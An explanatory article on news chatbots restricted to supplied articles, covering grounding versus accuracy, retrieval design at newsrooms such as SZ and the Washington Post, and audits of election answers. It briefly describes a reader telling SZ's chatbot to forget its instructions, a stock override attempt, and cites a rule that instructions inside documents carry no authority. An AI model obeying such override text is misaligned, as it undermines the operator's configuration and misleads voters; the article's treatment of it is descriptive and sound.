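# Chatbots that answer political questions only from supplied news articles: how source restriction works and where it fails

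## What does it mean for a chatbot to answer only from supplied articles?

A source-restricted chatbot is designed to answer questions using only articles or documents that someone has chosen for it. Several news organizations run one. Rai, the chatbot of the Philippine news site Rappler, draws on more than 400,000 published stories and on datasets of election results, candidates and voter rolls. Ask FT uses the Financial Times archive back to 2004, and Ask The Post AI uses the Washington Post's reporting, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *How Newsrooms Are Using AI Chatbots to Leverage Their Own Reporting*. Universities build them too. Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service, answers the public's questions about the European Union. Before Iceland's referendum of 29 August 2026 on resuming talks to join the EU, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues tested a version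 that answers from about 670 articles written by experts between 2011 and 2013 (*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, 2026).

Source restriction means confining a chatbot's answers to a collection of articles that an organisation has chosen, called the article set, through instructions, software design or both. Rappler, for example, wants its chatbot, Rai, to answer from Rappler's own stories because it has checked them and stands by them. Gemma Mendoza, who heads digital services at Rappler, told GIJN that the trouble with AI in general is that it "gets information from everywhere" and treats all of it alike.

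### What a model carries from training

All of these chatbots run on a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes its answers word by word. The model contains a network of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. During training, software feeds the network an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this process in more detail.

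By the end of training, a model's weights hold a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as about grammar. The model can name the capital of France, for example, without being given a document. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this parametric knowledge, because the weights are the model's parameters. Developers can't correct it as they would a line in a file. They can retrain the model, which is expensive, or try to edit single facts, but Augenstein warns that such edits can unintentionally change other facts.

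Parametric knowledge also stops at a date. Developers rarely train a finished model on new text on a large scale. *LLMLagBench* (2025) explains that this is impractical for big models and can damage what the model learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Each released model therefore has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2. A model with that cutoff may have learned a lot about the Icelandic referendum campaign, but it cannot have learned the result.

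A model's training cutoff is less exact than a single date suggests. *LLMLagBench* found several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly one for each stage of training. Some models also state a cutoff that is too early, yet invent events from long after their training ended. Models can also leave out events from before the cutoff. Vietnam redrew its administrative map in 2025, and *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on the change. With no date in the prompt, 12 of them gave only the old unit in 89–100% of their answers about units that the reform had absorbed. Many models that defaulted to the old map had learned of the reform, and they used the new map when the question named it. Models may make the same mistake about ministers and party leaders, who change more often than district boundaries do.

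### What the operator puts in front of the model

Facts can also reach an answer through the context, which is all the text the model receives for that answer: instructions, articles and the conversation so far. The context is new for each answer and does not change the weights, which are the same for every user. A model that had an article in its context on Monday has therefore not learned it by Tuesday. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a context limit of one million tokens for its current models, which is enough for several long novels. A token is a word or a piece of one.

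The organisation that runs a chatbot often did not train the model behind it. Such an organisation is called the operator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. It also mentions a company that builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model. Rappler is in roughly that position, since Rai runs on other companies' models and Rappler can swap one for another.

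Operators direct the model mainly through the system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user writes anything. For a restricted chatbot, the central line may be as short as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." This example comes from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of Google tests that measure how factual a model's answers are. Evrópuvefur's system prompt has a similar line, and adds that the model should say when the articles do not contain enough to answer.

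Model developers expect instructions of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, allows operators to restrict what the model does by default. Claude should generally follow a restrictive instruction, even an unexplained one, if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells its chatbot not to discuss the weather. A newspaper that tells its chatbot to answer only from the archive is surely an easier case. Claude should treat documents and search results, which they class as "conversational inputs", as information and never as orders, so an instruction inside an article has no authority of its own. These are Anthropic's aims, and Askell and colleagues concede that training might not always achieve them.

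### Memory, the open web or a fixed set

A model with no documents in its context answers from parametric knowledge alone. People call this answering from memory, though this memory is not a store where one could look things up.

A model with web search writes queries, and software adds the resulting pages to the model's context. This gives the model fresh material, but no editor has looked at it beforehand. The material depends on the search engine, the model's queries and what people have published.

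With a fixed article set, somebody has decided in advance what the model may draw on. A small set can fit whole in the model's context, but even at 300 tokens a story, Rappler's archive would come to 120 million tokens, more than a hundred times the limit that Anthropic lists. For a large set, software therefore searches for passages relevant to the question and gives the model only those. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). It appealed partly because developers could update a system's answers by replacing the documents instead of retraining the model. Web search works on the same principle but differs in who chose the collection. Einarsson and colleagues compared the two by having Evrópuvefur answer the same 287 questions with a fixed article set and with web search.

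Recalling facts and keeping to a document are separate skills, and Cheng and colleagues tested them separately. On hard factual questions with no tools, OpenAI's o3 scored 57% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31%. On long answers from a supplied document, o3 scored 36% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70%. Scores on the two tests are not directly comparable, and newer models have since replaced both of these. Still, an operator who picks a model for its general knowledge could end up with one that is bad at keeping to the supplied articles.

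Adding articles to the context does not change the model's weights, so the model keeps everything it learned in training. It needs much of that knowledge, if only to read English and to connect "the vote" with "the election". Answering "only from the articles" must therefore mean that the articles support what the finished answer asserts, not that the model uses no other knowledge.

### An invented election

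A made-up case will make this easier to follow. The city of Norvale, which does not exist, votes for mayor on 12 May. A chatbot for its voters has an article set of three items:

- Article A (2 May): candidate Reyes promises to freeze bus fares until 2028.
- Article B (5 May): the transport authority puts the cost of the freeze at 4 million a year.
- Article C (8 May): a poll has Reyes at 46% and Holm, the rival candidate, at 41%.

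### Grounded and accurate

An answer is grounded, or faithful, if the supplied articles support every claim in it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose testing a statement by putting "According to" and the source in front of it, then asking whether an ordinary listener would agree with the result. "According to article A, Reyes promises to freeze bus fares until 2028" passes. They also tie each statement to a time. Article C supports "Reyes leads by five points" as a report on polling in early May, but not as a description of election day.

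The test is stricter than it may seem because much political news consists of reported speech. "The transport authority puts the cost at 4 million a year" passes with article B. "The freeze will cost 4 million a year" arguably does not, since the article reports only the authority's estimate. A chatbot that shortens the first sentence to the second presents an official's estimate as a fact. Cheng and colleagues fail a whole answer if it contains even one unsupported claim.

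An answer is accurate if its claims are true of the world, regardless of what is in the articles. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave accuracy out of their test, taking the source as given and wanting its quality checked separately. An answer can have either property without the other, as four possible answers from the Norvale chatbot show. For the table, suppose that the reporter of article B miscopied the figure and that the authority's real estimate was 6 million.

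| | Accurate | Not accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "Reyes promises to freeze bus fares until 2028." Article A reports the promise, and Reyes did make it. | "The transport authority puts the cost at 4 million a year." Article B has this figure, and the figure is wrong. |
| **Not grounded** | "Norvale elects its mayor every four years." No article mentions this. The model learned it in training, and it is true. | "Holm promises to freeze fares too." No article mentions this, and Holm has promised nothing of the kind. |

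Source restriction targets the case in the bottom row. It doesn't stop the chatbot from repeating the wrong figure from article B, and an editor who compares the answer with the article will find that they match. Fixing that error means correcting the article. Under its policy for Rai, Rappler promises to look for the cause when a reader reports a mistake, and to correct the source material if needed.

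An article that was correct when published can also become false later. Experts wrote the Evrópuvefur archive while Iceland was negotiating to join the EU, and Iceland suspended the talks in 2013. A 2012 article that describes the talks as under way would still support the sentence "Iceland is negotiating to join the EU" today. Archives that continually add new stories are less exposed to this problem, provided the updates work. Rai's software is supposed to add new Rappler stories every 15 minutes, but GIJN reports that for several weeks one July it failed to include the latest ones, and some answers were out of date.

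The true but ungrounded answer, about the four-year term, is harder to judge because a voter who reads it learns something correct. There is still a case for calling it a failure, because nobody can use the articles to tell it apart from the false claim about Holm. Both answers came from the model's weights, and both may read equally well. An operator who allows true ungrounded answers will also let through some false ones. How many depends on how good the model's parametric knowledge of Norvale is, and for a small city it is probably not very good.

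### Three questions for the Norvale chatbot

Suppose a voter asks the chatbot what Reyes promises on bus fares, who won the election, and what the turnout was last time.

Article A is about bus fares. All three articles were published before the election result. Article C complicates the question of who won because it reports a poll, which is evidence of who will win but doesn't establish who did. If the operator adds an article about the result on 13 May, the chatbot can answer that question. None of the articles mentions turnout at the previous election, and someone would have to find an older article for that figure rather than wait for a new one. The model's training data may well include the turnout figure, but it can include the winner only if the training cutoff is after 12 May.

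A chatbot can abstain, declining to answer because the articles do not settle the question. GIJN asked the Washington Post's chatbot who ordered the assassination of Sir Henry Wilson in London in 1922, and it replied that it could not generate an answer. ChatGPT named Michael Collins as the likely culprit, a highly contentious claim. Instead of abstaining, a model can also answer from parametric knowledge, which is called fallback. For the turnout question, fallback might produce the right number, last decade's number, or an invented one.

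A system's coverage is the share of users' questions it answers. A Norvale chatbot that abstained on the winner and on turnout would make no errors and would have a coverage of one in three. Error counts therefore mean little without coverage. In the no-tools test by Cheng and colleagues, o3 got slightly more questions right than OpenAI's GPT-5, 57.0% against 55.7%. But o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Of the questions they attempted, GPT-5 got 64.3% right and o3 58.2%. A vague answer can have the same effect as declining. "Reyes has made promises about transport" is grounded and accurate, but it barely helps someone who asked about bus fares. In their document test, Cheng and colleagues mark such answers as inaccurate even when the document supports every word.

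## What do unrestricted chatbots get wrong about politics?

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer political questions from what they learned in training and whatever a web search finds, rather than from a supplied set of articles. About a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily (Pew Research Center, 2026), but only 15% got news from them at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025 (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). In mid-October, about three weeks before the midterm elections, 8% were using them for information about the elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*).

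These figures probably understate how many people see AI answers about politics, because search engines show them to people who never open a chatbot. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of how well AI platforms answer voters, cites a Pew finding that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above their search results.

Chatbots appeal to voters because researching candidates can take a long time. California had 61 candidates for governor in 2026, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* describes a Baltimore voter who spent about 20 hours on research before one election and an hour, with Claude's help, before the next.

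### Questions about how to vote

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank. For each of ten states they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as "Can I vote by mail in Arizona?", and five leading ones that hint at fraud. They asked everything in English and in Spanish, which made 2,400 answers. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, all with web search switched on. For the ordinary questions, the researchers first wrote out a full answer from official sources, and analysts then compared each model's answer with it.

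In English, 71% of the ordinary answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% had the main point right but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. About 6% gave rules or dates that no longer applied, and about 6% were wrong in some other way. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. In Spanish the overall figure fell to 55%, mostly because the answers left more out.

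The models did much better on the leading questions. They refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of the English answers and affirmed it in about 1%. Journalists and officials have debunked the well-known fraud stories many times, so a model has many corrections to draw on, but a change to Arizona's deadline for correcting a signature gets far less coverage.

De la Fuente and colleagues chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so error rates nationwide may be lower. They also asked each question only once and accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards of the consumer apps.

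The 12% of English answers that were outdated or inaccurate were all counted as potentially misleading, although some of the errors concerned details the voter had not asked about.

States United found fewer errors. In September and October 2025, its researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries three basic questions about registration and election dates for six states. They found that 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained at least one claim that conflicted with official state election websites. In January and February 2026, they collected 402 answers to a wider set of questions about three states and found no errors.

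Some of that improvement came from Google replacing its written summaries of election topics with bare lists of links, which it began doing during the second round. At least 79 of the 402 answers were such lists, which contain almost nothing that could be wrong. ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so its improvement may have come from better models or better search. But when the researchers asked who was running for governor, 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates left out at least one declared candidate. States United counted those answers as incomplete, not inaccurate.

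### Questions about candidates

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave seven chatbots election prompts involving twelve partisan sites made to look like local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one identified a cited site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Left-leaning sites appeared three times as often as right-leaning ones, which NewsGuard linked to the progressive networks having published much more. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

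By contrast, when De la Fuente and colleagues asked models ordinary questions, 60% of citations went to government sites and another 25% to civic nonprofits, and no model tended to cite partisan sources. The two results are compatible because every state publishes its own voting rules, while no office publishes a neutral account of a Senate candidate's record. Where local papers offer little coverage of a candidate, a partisan site imitating one may be among the few pages available. NewsGuard also built its prompts around such sites, so its 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general.

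Some people now build websites mainly for chatbots to read. In Washington Post tests quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026), ChatGPT cited one such site, the Ballot Brief, in 22% of its answers to election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. One man built the site with AI and runs it. Claude relied on nonprofit voter guides in the Post's first round of tests but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second. A chatbot's search system also affects which sites it uses. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT picked up a group of sites of unknown origin that Google's products avoided promoting.

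The companies usually reply that a chatbot is an aid and that users should check its answers against the primary source. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all made some version of this argument, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. The advice is sound, but many voters use a chatbot to avoid that work. OpenAI and Anthropic have also partnered with Democracy Works, a nonpartisan provider of voting information, and Claude shows a banner that links to the group's service. De la Fuente and colleagues note that their June tests may not fully reflect improvements from those partnerships.

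### Questions about the news

The BBC's *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025) is especially relevant to source restriction because the BBC told the chatbots to use its stories where possible. It opened its website to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and asked them 100 questions about the news. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced a factual error. Of the quotations attributed to BBC articles, 13% differed from the original or did not appear in the article.

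The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, repeated the exercise with the BBC on a larger scale in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common problem was sourcing, with serious faults such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20%.

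The journalists also checked whether each answer separated opinion from fact. The Norvale chatbot would fail this check if it stated the transport authority's estimate as a fact. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing.

### Why the error rates cannot be compared

The same test can support very different error rates, depending on how unanswered questions are counted. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a Washington Post test in which chatbots wrote 3,000 voter guides. The chatbots failed to find the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and when they did name a district, it was wrong 22% of the time. The article's subheading calls the first figure "a nearly 48-percent error rate", but a chatbot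 that finds no district has not given a false answer. Wrong districts made up 22% of the remaining 52%, or about 11% of all attempts.

The definition of failure matters just as much. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Whether an answer is biased, or should have cited a better newspaper, depends heavily on who is judging. ISD's failure rate for English answers also rises from 12% to 29% if incomplete answers count.

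The two studies also used different questions. States United asked when the primary election was. De la Fuente and colleagues asked that too, but also what happens to a mail ballot with a mismatched signature. The difference between the 0% from February and the 12% from June therefore doesn't show that chatbots had got worse.

Comparisons within one audit are safer, since the same judges score every model's answers to the same questions. But small gaps between models still mean little when the researchers ask each question only once, because a model can give a different answer the next time.

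### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from outdated training data. ChatGPT and Copilot told the BBC's testers that Rishi Sunak and Nicola Sturgeon were still in office after both had left. DeepSeek treated 2025 as the current election cycle in 36 of its answers to ISD. De la Fuente and colleagues also found that answers that cited no sources, probably because the model had not searched, were complete only a third of the time.

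An outdated answer can also come from an outdated web page, and an auditor who sees only the answer may not be able to tell whether the model or the page was at fault. In Arizona, every model except Gemini answered that voters had five business days after the election to fix a mismatched signature. That used to be the rule for elections with a federal office on the ballot, but a temporary law had changed it to five calendar days. Scores for Arizona were mediocre across all six models, so de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information was hard to find online. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which they attribute to differences in the models' abilities.

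Other errors come from poor web sources. Wilkins reports that false information in the Post's voter guides usually came from AI-written websites. NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims about twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier. Over that year, developers had connected them to the web and made them decline fewer questions, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The trend may not have lasted. In 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tried 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

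A model can also misread a good source, or read it correctly and lose something in the summary. The altered BBC quotations are one example. States United cites another, a study for the New York Times in which Google's AI summaries linked to pages that did not support the summaries' claims, at rates of 37% to 56% depending on the model. The study used everyday questions, not political ones.

Chatbots often left out an exception to Utah's vote-by-mail rules, though they could evidently find it. Mail ballots there have a field for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 a ballot without the number can still count if the signature matches. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. In answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number, but only four of those explained the exception.

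### What a fixed article set could change

Restricting a chatbot to a fixed set of articles works best against poor web sources. The chatbot cannot draw on The Ballot Brief unless an editor has added it to the collection. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the Inquirer that election tools should ideally use a curated, verified database for this reason, instead of the whole internet. The protection depends on the editors choosing reliable outlets.

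Stale memory is harder to fix by restricting sources. An article on Arizona's temporary law would give the model the right deadline, but only if somebody knows the law changed and adds the article. Otherwise, the model may repeat the old deadline from its training or from an old article still in the set. Candidate lists also need updating. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates for governor while States United was testing, and others could still file. An archive that nobody updated that week would have missed them too, and a restricted chatbot, unlike one with web search, could not have searched for them elsewhere.

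Restricting a chatbot to supplied articles would not stop it from misreading them. A model that alters a quotation from a BBC article on the open web can alter it just as easily when the article is in a fixed set. But a small collection makes such errors easier to catch, because an editor knows where to look for the original.

These audits tested only unrestricted chatbots, so none of them measured how much restriction would help overall. Measuring that requires a direct comparison, like the one Einarsson and colleagues made in Iceland.

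## How is such a chatbot built?

The Süddeutsche Zeitung (SZ), a German daily, ran a chatbot for the federal election of February 2025 that answered readers' questions from the newspaper's own content. In *Data and Democracy*, Hagemeister (2025) described its parts in a talk a few days after the vote. Before a model writes the answer, other steps classify the question, split it up, search the articles and pick a few passages. The answer can hardly be better than those passages.

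### Chunks and embeddings

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each article into chunks, which are passages short enough for several to fit in one prompt. For a news search experiment in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) cut 609 articles into 6,296 chunks of up to 256 tokens (a little under 200 words).

An embedding model then converts every chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Developers train this model to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, even if the texts share few words. For example, "Freeze bus fares" and "keep ticket prices where they are" should get similar embeddings. When a reader asks a question, the same model converts it into an embedding, and the software looks for the chunks with the most similar embeddings.

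The usual measure is cosine similarity. If one draws two embeddings as arrows, it is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + …) / (length of q × length of a)

The length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a Norvale voter asks what Reyes promises on bus fares, and the question's embedding is (4, 3). Its length is √(16 + 9) = 5.

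| Chunk | Embedding | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|
| Article A: Reyes promises a fare freeze | (3, 4) | (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 0.96 |
| Article B: the authority's cost estimate | (5, 0) | (4×5 + 3×0) / (5×5) = 0.80 |
| Article C: the poll | (0, 5) | (4×0 + 3×5) / (5×5) = 0.60 |

If the software passes on the two highest-scoring chunks, the model receives articles A and B but not the poll, which is fine for this question. But the scores only rank the chunks, so one always ranks first, even if none is relevant to the voter's question.

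### From the question to the passages

One SZ reader asked the chatbot for a Bolognese recipe, and another told it to forget its instructions and name the next German football champion. SZ handled such messages with a router, a step that labels each message "chat" or "retrieval". Chat messages go to a component that replies without searching and steers the conversation back to the election. If the router mislabels a political question as chat, the reader gets a reply that is not based on any articles.

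Messages labelled "retrieval" go to a step that splits broad questions into narrower ones. In Hagemeister's example, a question about the Greens and artificial intelligence became four separate questions about help for smaller companies, research, free competition and public trust. The chatbot can then run a search for each. This is useful because the embedding of a broad question can fall between several topics without being close to any of them.

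The software runs both a vector search, which compares embeddings, and a keyword search, which looks for the words themselves. Keyword search helps most with names. An embedding model may give two obscure local candidates similar embeddings, whereas a keyword search for "Holm" finds only chunks that contain "Holm". The software then scores the results for relevance, taking into account how recent they are.

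For some questions, SZ did not rely on the search. If a question contained certain words or combinations of words, the system always fetched articles that staff had chosen in advance, for example about the parties' candidate lists. This is probably the most dependable part of the design, since a person has decided which article answers the question, but it works only for questions the newsroom anticipated.

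### Writing, storing and watching the answers

A language model then receives the question, the selected chunks and an instruction to answer from them. SZ preferred a high-quality model to a faster or cheaper one. It also set a low temperature, which makes the model pick its most probable next words more often. This makes answers more consistent across readers, but it can't correct a bad passage. A further step suggests follow-up questions.

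SZ also cached answers, meaning that it stored them and reused them when someone asked the same or a very similar question. Caching saves money, and editors can check a stored answer before thousands of people read it. But a stored answer about the polls goes out of date, and someone who asks "Who can't vote by post?" could get the stored answer to "Who can vote by post?" because the questions are so similar.

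Certain sensitive words in a reader's message triggered an alert so that staff could react quickly. Such an alert may not stop a bad answer, but it can help staff notice one sooner. SZ also kept a set of test questions and regularly read what people had typed. In messages to an earlier chatbot, for the 2024 European election, staff saw strong interest in one very small party, and the politics desk wrote more about it. Hagemeister says the system still cannot be right all the time.

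### Failures before the model writes a word

The most common failure is probably not finding the right article. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC stories. More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot found the wrong source or no relevant one. When it found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. The share could well be different for a chatbot restricted to supplied articles, because the study's questions were multiple choice, which makes it easier to pick the answer out of a page, and because the open web has many more wrong pages than a newspaper's archive does.

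Banerjee and colleagues measured the problem on a fixed collection, using questions that needed two to four facts from different articles. The ten best chunks included at least one of the facts needed for 82% of the questions, but all the facts needed for only 19%. A voter's question about how Reyes and Holm differ on transport is of this kind. If the search finds only articles about Reyes, the model may give half an answer or suggest that Holm has no plan. Banerjee and colleagues used plain vector search, without keywords or splitting, so a system like SZ's should do better, though they did not test how much.

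Small changes in wording can also determine whether the search succeeds. In July 2024, The Washington Post launched Climate Answers, a chatbot restricted to its climate coverage. Nieman Lab's *Why “Sorry, I don’t know” is sometimes the best answer* (2024) reports that the chatbot declined a question about generative AI's impact on energy consumption but answered one about artificial intelligence's impact on the power grid. The Post had the articles, but a reader who got the refusal could easily have concluded that it had never covered the subject.

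A search can also find the right article but return the wrong part of it. Suppose article A goes on to report that the fare freeze depends on the council approving a parking levy. If the chunk ends just before that sentence, the model receives an unconditional promise, and an answer faithful to the chunk will misrepresent the article. Overlapping chunks make this less likely, but they don't help when the condition comes six paragraphs later. *LongR* (2026) warns that, in long documents, passages that closely match a question may omit the context needed to draw a conclusion.

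Political reporting is particularly prone to this problem because it often quotes false claims to refute them. Nieman Lab asked Vineet Khosla, the Post's chief technology officer, whether Climate Answers might repeat Donald Trump's claim that offshore wind turbines kill whales, which the Post had debunked. Khosla couldn't rule it out, though he was fairly confident about articles that state a claim and immediately call it false. But if the claim is in one chunk and the correction in the next, the model may receive only the claim.

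Chunks can also lose their headline, author and date. "The minister resigned yesterday" is of little use without a date. In a separate test, Banerjee and colleagues asked questions about research papers, identifying each by an author's name or a few words of its title. Adding the papers' titles and abstracts back to the retrieved passages improved the scores of four of the five models. The test had only 38 answerable questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the fix takes little work.

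### When an old article wins

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on when an article was published. Suppose Norvale's archive also has an article from four years ago, when Reyes promised to halve bus fares, and its embedding is (5, 5). Its similarity to the voter's question is 35 / (5 × 7.07) = 0.99, which is higher than article A's 0.96. If the software passes on only the top chunk, the chatbot will report a promise from the last campaign as if it were current.

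A simple remedy is to multiply each score by 0.9 for every year of the article's age. The old article falls to 0.65, and article A ranks first again. But a reader who asks what Reyes promised last time now gets the wrong article. The weight given to recency has to depend on the question, and readers often don't say which period they mean.

Noir's *EBU Neo* describes Neo, a chatbot system that the EBU built for its member broadcasters. The system extracts any time limits from the user's question, runs a keyword and vector search, and then grades and ranks the results. JournalismAI's *Beyond blue links* gives the example of a user who types only "Donald Trump?", which could be a request for a biography or for today's news. The team added filters that favour fresh articles when a question implies news, and it wanted the system to ask what the user meant when a question was unclear.

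ChatEurope, an EU-funded chatbot that promises to answer only from its media partners' reporting, shows what can happen when a chatbot mishandles dates. Shortly after its launch in 2025, it gave testers outdated election results when they asked about German politics. Asked about threats to Europe, it cited sources from 2018 and mentioned air pollution but not Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to The Decoder's *EU-funded ChatEurope news chatbot delivers outdated and incorrect answers*. One of the partners later conceded in DW Innovation's *ChatEurope* that the tool "under-delivered at first", but reported a lot of improvement since, without giving figures.

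The Post has had the same trouble. In September 2025, a blogger used the "Ask" tab in its app to ask about a current story and got an answer about an earlier incident involving a British ambassador to the US. A more specific question got a more useful answer, according to One Man and His Blog's *Harnessing AI for audiences at the Washington Post* (2025). Local papers may find it harder, since they publish nearly the same story about the council budget every year. Dokters's *Building a Local News RAG* lists outdated information and articles with nearly identical meaning among the problems at the Neue Osnabrücker Zeitung, a German regional daily.

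### What other newsrooms chose

Newsrooms differ most in what they do when the search finds no good match. The Post sets a minimum relevance score for Ask The Post AI, its chatbot for the whole newspaper. If no article reaches that score, the reader gets no answer, even if the Post has published a relevant article, according to its launch announcement (Price, 2024, *Experimental Research Tools*). Ask! NIKKEI, from the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, also gives no answer when it can't retrieve a related article, an engineering manager told the Reuters Institute (*What Nikkei learnt from building its own Japanese AI chatbot*).

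The threshold is hard to set. At 0.7, the Norvale chatbot would use articles A and B and ignore the poll. At 0.97, it would decline a question that article A answers. Electify was a tool that answered questions about the 2024 European election from party manifestos and parliamentary speeches. Its developers found that making answers more accurate meant refusing more questions (PyCon DE's *Electify*). Jason Langsner, a product manager at the Post, singles out the related task of teaching a model to recognise when the Post's coverage is too thin for a solid answer (Langsner, in *The Washington Post*).

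Aftonbladet, a Swedish daily, took a different approach with its general news chatbot, Hej Aftonbladet. Schori's *What do YOU want to know?* describes two databases. One contains Aftonbladet's articles, and the other contains facts about the newspaper and the chatbot, plus general knowledge for questions the articles don't cover. The second database lets the chatbot answer more questions while still using supplied text rather than the model's memory. But unless the chatbot shows its source, a reader may not realise that an answer came from this database and not from a news story.

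Hej Aftonbladet also takes sports results directly from data services. News archives are often a poor source of such figures. GIJN reports that Bill Grueskin of Columbia Journalism School found that Ask FT summarised the trade war between China and the US well but seemed unable to say how many cars Tesla sold in 2024. Turnout and results are the obvious figures for an election chatbot to keep in a table rather than search for in stories.

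Aftonbladet's earlier chatbots, built for the European and American elections of 2024, were meant to answer only questions about politics and elections. They drew on a database of thousands of the newspaper's own articles and surveys. Staff kept adding news and entered the results after the vote. The San Francisco Chronicle built a chatbot about a single candidate, Kamala Harris, using its coverage of her since 1995. It warned readers that some answers would reflect the time when the articles were written, according to O’Rourke in *SFChronicle publishes Kamala Harris News Assistant, powered by AI and vast archive*. Without dates in the answer, a reader could mistake a position Harris held as district attorney for her position as a presidential candidate.

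Nikkei's chatbot leaves interviews out of its article set because the newspaper's legal department decided that Nikkei shares the copyright in an interview with the person interviewed. This may not matter much for business news, but in a political archive the same rule would remove many of the articles in which politicians explain their views at length.

### What still runs, and what the makers report

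Several of these tools were tied to a vote that is now over. The longer-lasting ones leave a patchier trail.

| Tool | Article set | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SZ election assistant | SZ's own content | Built for the February 2025 election |
| Aftonbladet's election chatbots | Thousands of Aftonbladet articles and surveys | Built for the 2024 elections, then replaced by a general chatbot |
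| Hej Aftonbladet | Three years of articles, plus a second database | Probably running; on a webinar programme in March 2026 |
| Climate Answers and Ask The Post AI | Climate coverage; all Post articles since 2016 | The Post was still experimenting with conversational news in May 2026 |
| Kamala Harris News Assistant | Chronicle stories since 1995 | Built for the 2024 campaign; unclear whether it is still online |
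| Ask! NIKKEI | Nikkei articles since 2020, mostly from the latest 18 months | Unclear |
| EBU Neo | More than 3.9 million articles from EBU members; each public version uses its broadcaster's own | Probably running; on the same programme in March 2026 |

The March programme comes from ChatEurope's *News chatbots*, which also lists ChatEurope itself. Me, Myself, and AI's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an interview with Khosla, covers the Post's experiments but does not make clear which of the Post's chatbots are still open to readers. Swedish Radio, SwissInfo and the Latvian broadcaster LSM have put versions of Neo on their websites. The Swedish version covers stories from October 2020 onwards and adds new ones in real time, according to EBU's *Ask away* (2025).

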